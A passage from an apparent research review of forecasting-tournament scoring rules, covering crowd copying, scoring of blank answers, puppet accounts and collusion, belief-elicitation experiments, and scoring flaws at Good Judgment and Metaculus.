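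Copying a median doesn't guarantee this. The median of the three forecasts is 0.4, which scores 0.36 if the event happens, slightly worse than the average score of 0.337. Metaculus, whose crowd forecast is a median, says that it nevertheless beats most forecasters, so copying it should usually help. On Good Judgment Open, the accuracy score subtracts the median of the forecasters' Brier scores from each forecaster's own, according to Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, that median is the score of the median forecast, so copying the median forecast gives an accuracy score of zero.

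Copying doesn't change the crowd forecast at first, but Sempere and Lawsen worry that it makes the forecast slow to react to news, because people who copy to pick up a few points seldom come back to update. Suppose 10 forecasters say 30% and 40 others copy them. If news then moves the 10 to 80% and the copiers don't update, the average of all 50 rises only to 40%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* adds that the crowd looks unnaturally confident when a thousand people have all entered exactly 35.8%.

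The same post reports that in 2021, critics of Metaculus's scoring accepted that it was proper but objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to answer and how hard to work. The identity implies that if the forecasts on each question have a standard deviation of 10 points, copying the mean earns 0.01 per question, or 1.0 over a hundred questions. Research that uncovers a 20-point error in the crowd forecast adds 0.04. In a prediction market, by contrast, someone who accepts the current price can expect no profit.

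Copying gains less as more people do it, because each extra copier brings the average score closer to the crowd's. In the example with three forecasts, the gain halves once three others are also copying. Sempere and Lawsen see little harm in new users starting from the crowd forecast and adjusting it slightly, since the adjustments may improve it and the users get practice.

### Filling in the blanks

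Imputation can also remove the reward for skipping. The table shows how much a forecaster who knows the true probability can expect to improve their Brier score by answering, under four rules for scoring blanks. The "others' average" column assumes that the other entrants' forecasts have a mean equal to the crowd forecast and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Crowd forecast | True probability | Blank scored as crowd forecast | Blank scored as others' average | Blank scored as 50% | Blank given worst possible score |
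|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

No entry is negative, so a well-informed forecaster never gains by skipping. If skipped questions were left out of the average instead of given an imputed score, a forecaster averaging 0.16 would skip all but the first.

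If a tournament fills blanks with the crowd forecast, it rewards entrants only for improving on the crowd. This produces the same ranking as adding up each entrant's edge over the crowd forecast, because everyone starts from the crowd's score and improves on it or worsens it question by question. It also saves people from copying the crowd by hand. But Sempere and Lawsen note that it does not reward whoever forecasts first. Once that person's forecast becomes the crowd's, everyone who left the question blank is given the same forecast.

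Whether blanks can be scored as zero depends on the scale. A raw Brier score of zero is perfect, so nobody would have a reason to answer. On a score measured against the other entrants, zero means average performance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of tournament forecasters, applies this rule by multiplying each person's average standardized score by the share of questions they answered. Someone who averages 20 but answers only half the questions gets 10. Copying the crowd's mean forecast still scores better than leaving a blank, by an amount equal to the variance of the forecasts. Forecasters who expect to do worse than average and won't copy the crowd are better off not answering, even though Lewis thinks the crowd benefits from weaker forecasters too.

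A blank scored as 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, the maximum of p(1 − p). Forecasters therefore have good reason to answer, but they gain most by repeating what everyone already knows, as in the table's first row. Scoring blanks as 50% makes most sense where there is no crowd to consult. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, originally filled a model's missing answers with the crowd forecast on questions taken from forecasting platforms and markets, and with 50% on questions generated from datasets.

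Schuler and colleagues propose the harshest rule, under which every day without a forecast counts as the worst possible error. They object that Good Judgment Open's accuracy score gives zero for the days before a person's first forecast. Someone who says 25% for both days of a two-day question that resolves "yes" therefore gets twice the penalty of someone who says it only on the second day, when more information was available. This gives forecasters who doubt their own judgment a reason to wait. Under the proposed rule, even a person with no idea should enter 50% at once, because this cuts the expected penalty by three quarters compared with leaving the day blank. The organizer then gets many early forecasts that contain no information.

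### Puppet accounts

An entrant can improve a relative score by making the competition worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who does this with a Sybil attack, opening extra accounts and using them to enter bad forecasts on the questions she has answered herself. Suppose her Brier score on a question is 0.15 and her ten rivals average 0.20, which gives her an edge of 0.05. She then adds five accounts that answer 0% or 100% at random, which score 0.50 on average. The average she is measured against rises to 0.30, and her edge triples to 0.15.

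Her ten rivals gain about as much as she does, because the puppets worsen their benchmark too. The attack therefore helps her only against people who did not answer that question, and it works best on questions that few others chose.

Puppet accounts are a problem mainly because they are free to create. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) describes betting schemes that compare each player's score with an average weighted by the size of everyone's bets. A puppet that bets nothing has no effect on that average, and one that does bet loses more than its owner gains.

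Real people can also collude. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) proves that under a broad class of relative scores, any group of at least two entrants, but not all of them, can make a guaranteed profit by coordinating their reports. By the variance identity, if the people who believe 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 all report their average, 0.5, their combined Brier score drops from 1.01 to 0.75 whatever happens, at the expense of everyone outside the group. The organizer also can't tell what each of them believed. With equal stakes and a large field, the most profitable group is half the entrants.

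### Whether choosing questions helps the crowd

Some selective answering may improve the crowd forecast. Forecasters have limited time, and Tetlock advises them in *Superforecasting* to "focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off." Sempere and Lawsen concede that skipping under a relative score might lead people to use their attention better, and Lewis calls it "partly a good thing" that forecasters have a reason to seek out questions where the consensus is weak.

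This defense does not work for the plain average Brier score, which rewards people for choosing questions whose answers are already nearly certain. It works much better for a relative score, because the expected edge, (c − p)², is exactly how much the crowd's expected Brier score would improve if it adopted the forecaster's number. Averaging the relative scores undermines this incentive, because it gives the best forecasters the most reason to skip questions. If the scores are summed instead, a forecaster short of time still starts with the crowd's largest errors, but has no reason to skip the small ones if time remains.

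These calculations assume that forecasters know where the crowd is wrong. Real forecasters have to guess, and researchers have studied whether those in the Good Judgment Project choose questions well. The score also doesn't depend on how much a question matters. Correcting the chance of a nuclear exchange from 2% to 8% earns the same 0.0036 as correcting a football team's chances from 52% to 58%. An organizer who wants people to work on the nuclear question has to give it more weight before anyone knows the outcome.

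## Experiments on whether people distort their forecasts

To show that someone misreported a belief, a researcher needs to know what the belief was. Researchers can seldom tell this from tournament records, because a forecast of 90% may be an exaggeration or an honest mistake. Experimenters can get around this problem either by telling people the correct probability and seeing whether they repeat it, or by randomly assigning people to different rules and comparing their forecasts.

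### Explaining a truthful rule

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability they were then asked to report. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. The students saw on screen the chance that it had chosen red, such as 8 in 10, and then reported how likely red was. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment.

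Each student could win $8, with a probability equal to 1 minus the Brier score of their report. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule. Like the lotteries that Witkowski and colleagues proposed, it should encourage even risk-averse people to report honestly. Every student read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else the students learned about the payment.

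| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% | Reports shifted toward 50% when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Also how the draw worked, in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Exact chances of winning, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
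| Exact chances of winning, without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |

The rate of false reports nearly doubled when students saw exactly how a truthful rule would pay them. The average false report in the last group was off by 17 percentage points.

The payoffs suggest why students misreported. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning the $8 if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, so the overall chance falls by only one percentage point, to 83%, while the chance in the blue case rises by 15 points. One participant explained staying at 50% because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways." The calculator, which worked out the overall chance of winning, reduced the misreporting but did not eliminate it, so some students had probably failed to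 combine the two chances correctly. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the misreporting, because a separate measure of it did not predict who misreported.

In another version, the students chose directly among the pairs of winning chances, with no mention of reporting a belief. Most still failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance, and they erred toward the pairs that correspond to forecasts near 50%. They hedged even though they weren't competing against anyone.

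The students also did the harder task of updating their forecasts after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. When the correct answer was well away from 50%, those who saw the exact payoffs answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who did not. A similar problem arose when a Brier-type score determined how much money people received instead of their chance at a prize. In an online test with 60 people in each group, giving details of the payment raised the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

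A shift toward 50% can hide real differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated an older study of gender and competition, asking 142 students to estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among students who did not see the payoffs, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. Among students who saw the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

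### How general the effect is

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias toward the center. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but because it used the same data, it can't show how other people would behave. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon ran a new comparison online, summarized in 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than asking people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy, and participants who were good with numbers did no better under it than the rest.

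The main evidence against distortion comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. Their participants at Ohio State University answered alone and also in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number in a chat window, which let the researchers see whether people planned to misreport. When individuals were asked about a jar in which 12 of 20 marbles were red, 96.6% of those under the binarized rule gave the correct 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payoffs. For a fair coin, 84.8% of those under the binarized rule answered correctly, compared with 93.7% of those who saw no payoffs.

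They also tested a linear rule, which rewards lying. Under this rule, the chance of winning equals the probability a participant gave to the outcome that occurred, as in the naive rule from the die example. For the jar, someone who honestly reports 60% wins 52% of the time, while someone who reports 100% wins 60% of the time. Even so, about 90% of the 60 participants answered 60% when working alone. In 26 of 30 pairs, the chats showed no sign that anyone experimented with the payoffs or departed from a stated belief. On another question, one pair noticed that entering 100 would raise their chance of winning from 52% to 60%, and they entered it.

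People in Ohio gave up 8 percentage points by answering honestly, while people in Pittsburgh distorted their answers even though they lost a point or more by doing so. The questions may explain part of the difference. The pull toward the center in Pittsburgh was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%, and Healy and Kagel's two easy probability questions had answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little or no room for such a pull. The screens also differed. The Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider and saw new payoffs with every movement, while Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number.

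Healy and Kagel followed up with five groups of online participants, each of about 100 US adults (Healy 2026, *ExpEcon Methods*). They conclude that the results depend on the interface. They also warn against treating the results as a failed replication, because the participants, the wording and the size of the payments had all changed.

The two teams nearly agree on a remedy. Healy and Kagel would explain the payment in the instructions, keep the numbers off the screen where people answer, and tell people that honesty pays best. This resembles the second row of the table, where misreporting was low. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the rule altogether, since the point of paying people is that they know what they are being paid for. A tournament could hardly hide its rule anyway, because entrants see their scores for months and can work it out.

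### Contests and pay for the crowd's accuracy

*Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) included a real winner-take-all contest, unlike the experiments above, where people weren't competing. Participants predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Each "expert" saw ten sample flips that everyone could see and ten more that nobody else could. The two samples were equally informative, so the honest prediction was halfway between the estimates they implied.

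Peker mainly studied a different incentive, which paid each expert for the accuracy of the crowd's average. Suppose the shared flips suggest 60 heads and an expert's private flips suggest 70. The expert's honest prediction is 65. If four other people have seen only the shared flips and all say 60, the expert has to say 85 to bring the average of the five to 65. Peker calls this self-extremizing, which means moving a prediction away from the shared information, not necessarily toward 0 or 100.

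In the first study, 321 people each made ten predictions, and the rest of each crowd consisted of computer-generated forecasters that always repeated the shared sample. Experts with a stake in the crowd's accuracy moved their predictions an average of 4 to 6 points further from the shared information than experts paid for their own accuracy. Most of those who moved in the right direction did not go far enough, and only a few did so consistently.

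A second study put human forecasters in the crowd and added a contest, in which ten experts competed for £18 that went to whoever came closest on one randomly chosen coin. Compared with experts paid for their own accuracy, those paid for the crowd's accuracy showed an average shift of 3.4 points. The contestants showed an average shift of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Contestants still departed from the honest halfway prediction more often than people paid for their own accuracy did, but about as often toward the shared information as away from it. Peker had expected a weak effect because, in theory, contestants stand out to avoid sharing the prize, and ties are rare among ten people. The result is evidence against the idea that every contest makes people exaggerate their private information, but it doesn't show whether a larger contest would, as Lichtendahl and colleagues'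 model predicts.

Peker's experiment also does not show whether contestants push probabilities toward 0% or 100%, because its participants predicted a quantity rather than a probability. A limited search found no laboratory experiment comparing winner-take-all with proportional pay for probability forecasts, the comparison most needed to test the theory.

An experiment outside forecasting suggests that people gamble when a contest makes the option obvious. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2019), in *Grind or Gamble?*, let contestants invest in a higher average performance, a wider spread of possible performances, or both. Under a winner-take-all prize they invested substantially in spread, as theory predicts. A scheme with three levels of prize curbed this investment, but not completely. These contestants could choose to widen the spread directly, whereas forecasters have to discover that exaggerating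 a forecast widens the spread of their possible scores.

### Scoring people against other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule that pays forecasters more the closer they come to the median forecast of another group. The rule is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented, but the test used questions with checkable answers to measure accuracy.

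The researchers recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, hurried or gave impossible answers. Everyone forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed to come closest to the actual outcomes, and another to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The top five in each group won $100 each. A control group also had five $100 prizes, awarded by random draw.

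| Group | People | Median error of middle forecast | Median error over all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. On the main measure, the middle forecast, the two scored groups were indistinguishable and both did better than the control group. On the second measure, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03). But that measure is flawed because it uses the squared distance from each of a person's five percentile forecasts to the outcome, so people could improve their expected result by entering the same number five times instead of an honest range. The small advantage may come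 from narrower ranges rather than better judgment.

Asking people to predict good forecasters did not make them noticeably worse at predicting the world. This is some evidence against the worry that entrants scored against their best peers, as in WOMAC, would predict one another instead of the event. But the questions were about public matters, on which few participants could have known anything that the superforecasters did not. Karger and colleagues accept that people with private information would have a reason to leave it out of their forecasts, and they propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, though people who read the same newspapers are unlikely to find information independently.

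The experiment measured accuracy and effort but could not measure honesty, because nobody knew what the participants believed. It also did not compare a contest with proportional pay, since both scored groups competed for a place in the top five. But it did show that a contest can be better than no reward for accuracy, even when the prize averages little more than a dollar per person.

### Hiding other people's forecasts

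Da and Huang (2020) studied herding on Estimize, a website where professional analysts and amateurs predict companies' earnings. Until late 2015, users could see one another's estimates before entering their own. In an abstract for ABFER's *Annual Conference*, a finance meeting, Da and Huang describe working with the site to restrict what users could see, for randomly selected stocks and users. The independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus.

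The site's ordinary records had pointed the same way. They covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings releases from 730 firms, according to the WashU news article *Research on the wisdom of crowds*. Herding made users "individually smarter, but collectively dumber", and did the most damage when influential users forecast early. In such records, users may look up other estimates mainly for companies that are hard to predict, a problem that the experiment's random assignment deals with. Estimize was persuaded and began hiding estimates from users who had not yet entered their own.

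Using other people's estimates made individual forecasts more accurate, so a proper scoring rule doesn't discourage this kind of herding, and rewards it if the score depends only on the forecaster's own accuracy. To discourage it, the organizer has to change what people see or reward them for improving the crowd's forecast. The experiment varied the information people saw but not their rewards, so it can't show how much people would copy under a different scoring rule.

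### Leaving exam questions blank

Exams offer the best evidence on how people decide whether to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a quarter of a point and a blank scores zero. Answering raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 20% chance of being right. With five options, a blind guess scores zero on average, and a candidate who can rule out one option gains an average of a sixteenth of a point by guessing among the rest.

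Many test-takers leave questions blank when wrong answers are penalized. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave people practice questions from American history exams. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a small penalty and the test was presented as a real college entrance exam, women answered fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material about equally well and were equally confident. Differences in risk tolerance explained only part of the gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

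Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found the same pattern at much higher stakes in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*. When Chile removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam, a large gender gap in skipped questions shrank. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates. Chile changed the rule for everyone at once, so this is a comparison across years rather than a randomized experiment, but it fits the laboratory result. Whether candidates leave a question blank depends on their willingness to gamble as well as on what they know, so an examiner who treats blanks as ignorance will misjudge cautious candidates.

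### From an hour in the laboratory to months in a tournament

In the Pittsburgh experiment, lowering a forecast from 80% to 70% cost a student an expected 8 cents, or 1% of the $8 prize. A tournament entrant may be competing for thousands of dollars, a job or the title of superforecaster. Larger stakes could make people respond more carefully to the scoring rule, so that they answer more honestly when it rewards honesty and exaggerate more in a contest for first place. Larger stakes could also make people more anxious to avoid a conspicuous failure. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because none of them put a participant's reputation at risk.

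There is some evidence that practice also affects reports. In one experiment by Danz and colleagues, 60 Pittsburgh students learned about the payoffs only from the results after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Healy describes a 1989 experiment by Nelson and Bessler that compared a proper rule with a linear one, using only risk-neutral people. Reports under the two rules were the same in the early periods and differed later. A single session with unfamiliar rules may therefore understate how much people respond to a scoring system they have used for months. But the Pittsburgh students' reports moved away from the ones that paid best, so experience does not guarantee that people learn the optimal strategy.

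Tournament entrants also choose to take part, and they probably include more people who enjoy working out a scoring rule than a sample of students does. The Estimize experiment avoids this problem by studying a platform's own forecasters. A tournament organizer could test the effect of rewards in the same way, by giving all entrants the same questions and randomly assigning half to be paid for rank and half in proportion to their scores. This comparison wouldn't require knowing what any entrant believed. If the half competing for rank gave systematically more extreme probabilities, the reward would be the likely cause.

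## The record of the Good Judgment Project and Good Judgment Open

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters worked on real questions for months at a time. Since the project's records don't show what they believed, evidence of strategic answering has to come mainly from the scoring formula and what forecasters wrote about their tactics.

### How the project scored and paid its forecasters

IARPA judged all the competing teams on accuracy, measured by the Brier score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project scored individuals in the first two seasons, from September 2011 to April 2013. Forecasters gave a probability for each question they chose and could change it until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The project calculated a Brier score for each day, averaged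 these over the days a question was open, and then averaged over questions. The project used Brier's original scale, so the figures below are half the published ones.

The Good Judgment Project paid everyone who forecast at least 25 questions the same amount, $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. It rewarded accuracy with status. Leaderboards showed the scores of the top 10% in each experimental group, and the very best forecasters could join an elite team the following year.

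Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of these forecasters and found that those who updated more often were more accurate. The scoring method may explain part of this link, because a forecast counts every day until the forecaster changes it. Someone who reacts to news on day 10 instead of day 50 has 40 fewer days of an outdated forecast in their average.

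### Unanswered questions and late forecasts

The clearest account of how the Good Judgment Project scored unanswered questions comes from participants' comments on the LessWrong post *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project*. One participant in the 2014–15 season recalled that the project gave each blank the median score of the group members who had answered. The post's author then recognized these as the scores that the site had listed in grey. The rule may have been different in other groups or seasons.

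Such a rule makes easy questions worth little. The post's author had hoped to do well by picking questions with predictable outcomes, and answered 8 out of about 100. Because the median was filled in for the rest, the author was very likely to finish near the middle, and did.

The other participant instead looked for questions, even hard ones, on which the rest of the group might be overconfident. On four questions, this person scored 0.25 or worse but still beat the group by 0.035 to 0.075. Their overall score stayed in the best 20% of the group. The project did not consider such selective answering cheating, and its training course advised people to choose questions on which they had an edge.

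The same participant also found that it helped to "just wait". News coverage had prompted many of the questions, and the crises behind them often eased within weeks. On a question about whether Quebec would hold a referendum on its ties with Canada in 2014, they made no forecast until October, then entered 5% and soon lowered it to 0%. Their final score was half the group's already tiny score.

Forecasters could improve their scores by waiting because, as Schuler and colleagues describe, the project averaged a person's scores only over the days on which they had a forecast. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event doesn't happen. People who forecast from the start say 30% for the first 50 days and 5% after that, so their scores average 0.046. Someone who joins on day 51 and also says 5% gets a better score, 0.0025, without having shown better judgment.

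Good Judgment Open's accuracy score removes this advantage by comparing each forecaster with the median for each day, so the latecomer in the example would gain nothing.

A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the site's software, defended this design on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name BenRoesch, partly because nobody needs to answer every question or copy the crowd. The developer conceded that the incentives for choosing questions were imperfect in some cases, but said that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem. The company had also tried awarding prizes by lottery, which the developer said "seemed somewhat helpful".

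A relative score gives people a reason to keep useful information to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen report that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open come with blank comments. BenRoesch agreed about the incentive but pointed out that everyone can see the forecasts, so a misleading comment is easy to spot if its author's forecast contradicts it.

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to teams and showed them a team score, which gave them a reason to share information. Mellers and colleagues found that team members were more accurate than people who worked alone. Within teams, those who commented more also tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was modest (about 0.2). Teams changed both what people knew and what they were rewarded for, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

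### How the project chose superforecasters

After the first season, the project put the five best performers from each of its 12 experimental groups into five elite teams. It described these 60 people as the top 2%, although they were closer to 3% of the 2,246 people who had started the season.

If the superforecasters had reached the top by luck, their results should have fallen back toward the average in the second season. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) found no sign of this in that season or the next. But the superforecasters now had excellent teammates, which probably improved their forecasts and could have hidden some falling back.

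Waiting does not explain their lead either. The table shows average second-season Brier scores for forecasts made at different times on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Working alone, trained in probability | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
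| Ordinary teams, trained in probability | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Late forecasts were much more accurate in every group, so waiting helped. But the superforecasters were already far ahead in the first week, when their forecasts were about as accurate as the last-week forecasts of people working alone. Easy questions don't explain the superforecasters' lead either, because they still led by a wide margin when Mellers and colleagues compared people only with others who had answered the same question.

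The company now recruits Superforecasters from Good Judgment Open, where candidates need more than 100 forecasts and a high rank, so the title depends partly on that site's scoring rule.

### Ranking by earnings or by Brier score

Some of the project's forecasters traded in prediction markets instead of stating probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to either a market, which ranked traders by earnings, or a "prediction poll", which ranked people by Brier score. Poll forecasters worked alone or in teams.

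Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison left out the superforecasters.

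The experiment can't show whether one ranking rule produces more honest forecasts than the other, because the market and poll groups also differed in what they entered, what they could see and how the researchers combined their answers.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that rankings by earnings were less stable from one season to the next than rankings by Brier score, as might be expected when a single large bet can account for much of a trader's profit. Yet the top 2% of traders did about as well in an elite poll as forecasters who had qualified through polls. Working in elite teams may have evened out some of the differences between the two groups.

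### Whether choosing questions reveals skill

When people choose their own questions, an average score of 0.10 on easy questions may reflect less skill than 0.15 on hard ones. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues addressed this in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* by adapting a method from exam research to probability forecasts. An item response model estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together, so a good forecast counts for more on a question that most people got wrong. The researchers applied the method to a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which people had answered different questions at different times.

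A model of this kind uses the forecasts people made but not their decisions to answer or skip questions. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) therefore extended one to include which questions each person chose to answer. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, so these choices provided information about ability that the forecasts alone did not.

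This finding concerns how many questions people answered, and is not evidence that anyone improved their score by picking easy ones. It does suggest that filling blanks with the median score slightly favors people who leave many blanks, because they tend to be weaker forecasters.

Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could also give people a new incentive to take part. But if answering more questions raised a person's estimated ability, weak forecasters could copy the crowd on every question, and the number of answers would no longer distinguish good forecasters from weak ones.

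### The early-resolution flaw

Mellers and colleagues call the Brier score strictly proper. That is true of the score for a single day but not of Good Judgment Open's average over the days a question stays open, because questions such as "Will the minister leave office this year?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only once the year is over.

In Sempere and Lawsen's example of a year-long question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and no chance of happening at any other time, does best to report 74% until then. An error in those two weeks counts 26 times as much if the event happens. The table compares this report with the honest one, assuming the forecaster reports 0% for the rest of the year if the question is still open.

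| Report for the first two weeks | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Expected score with fixed daily weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.810 | 0.0004 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74% | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

Reporting 74% reduces the expected penalty by about two-thirds. The distortion can be larger on longer questions. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that, the best first-day report is about 88%. The figure printed in the paper is higher, but its formula gives 88%. Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd doesn't change the best report.

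Metaculus fixes this by dividing each day's score by the number of days the question is scheduled to last, which sets each day's weight before the question opens. Each day then works like a separate question with a known weight, so the total is proper. With this change, the honest report has by far the best score, as the last column of the table shows.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. It added that the private platform where superforecasters work has a proper scoring rule. This is the company's own account, and it leaves out the other participants' reasons.

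For Good Judgment Open, Schuler and colleagues give a scoring formula from November 2020 that divides by the number of days the question was open to forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen's 2021 description matches it. The site may have changed its rule since then.

### Whether forecasters responded to the flaw

Sempere and Lawsen consider the early forecasts too high on a Good Judgment Open question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The flaw would encourage such forecasts. He had been in office for 2,346 days when the question opened, and a simple rule based only on his time in office would have put his chance of leaving within the next six months at about 7%.

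This is weak evidence, because it concerns a single question and people had an honest reason to start well above 7%. The question opened in October 2020, when protesters in Bangkok were demanding his resignation.

Sempere and Lawsen don't think these forecasters were deliberately gaming the score. People can pick up a habit of starting high from the scores they receive, and those who happen to start high may rise in the rankings without knowing why.

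A comment on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site that ran on the same software, is more direct evidence of a motive. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. A forecaster in the site's top 1% wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". Fixing the daily weights would not remove this motive, because it comes from the long wait for points.

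### Whether the flaw exaggerated the benefit of aggregate extremizing

The Good Judgment Project extremized its aggregate forecasts in the tournament it won, and Sempere and Lawsen ask whether some of the apparent benefit of extremizing came from the flawed score. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening at the halfway point of a question and otherwise won't happen. Raising the forecast for the first half from 60% to 75% improves the expected score by 11% under the flawed rule, but worsens it by 9% if the daily weights are fixed. Researchers who tuned their method on past scores could have picked up such gains without knowing their source.

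They estimate that the effect was probably small. By Good Judgment's figures, the superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's, so the project would still have won even if the flaw had given it an unfair advantage of 10% or 20%. This is a good argument that the project deserved to win, but it doesn't show how much extremizing contributed.

A better reason to doubt that the flaw explains the benefit is that the flaw rewards higher forecasts for events that can close a question early, whereas extremizing lowers every forecast below 50%. If the event in the last example has a 30% chance instead of 60%, the best report under the flawed rule is 46%. Extremizing from 30% to 15% would worsen the expected score by 26% under the flawed rule, compared with 11% under fixed weights. On questions like this, the flaw makes extremizing look worse than it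 is. Most events that might happen before a deadline probably have less than a 50% chance, so the flaw may have hidden some of the benefit instead of exaggerating it.

BenRoesch reported that simple extremizing also improved the Brier scores of crowd forecasts on Cultivate Labs' platforms, even where people could see the crowd forecast before entering their own. If the company measured this with the same time-weighted average, the result has the same weakness. BenRoesch also wondered whether contests that encourage overconfidence might improve the crowd forecast, but called this speculation.

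The project's published data could help settle the dispute. A researcher could score the same crowd forecasts with and without extremizing, first with the original average and then with fixed daily weights, and see how much its benefit changes.

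## The record of Metaculus

Metaculus has changed its scoring rules several times since 2021 and has usually explained why in public. It tested most of the changes on data from old tournaments, not in experiments, so the evidence is mainly the platform's own accounts and calculations from the formulas.

### Points that rewarded volume

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked its users mainly by "Metaculus Points". Metaculus describes these as a proper score that rewarded people both for beating an impartial baseline and for beating other forecasters. As Sempere and Lawsen explain, people generally lost points only if they were both wrong and confident, so they could climb the rankings by answering as many questions as possible.

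One of the two, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that somebody who entered the crowd's median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months, but this wasn't tested. They also found at least one person in the top ten whose forecasts had been less accurate per question than the crowd's.

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with two accuracy rankings. One of them, Baseline Accuracy, still rewards volume. It adds up Baseline scores, which compare a forecast with pure chance. On a yes-or-no question the Baseline score is

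100 × (1 + log₂ q)

where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Answering 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. If the crowd says 90% and is well calibrated, someone who copies it earns 53 points on average. When a reader on the forum LessWrong raised this problem, Metaculus agreed that a copier would get a high Baseline Accuracy score, and said it was watching for such behavior.

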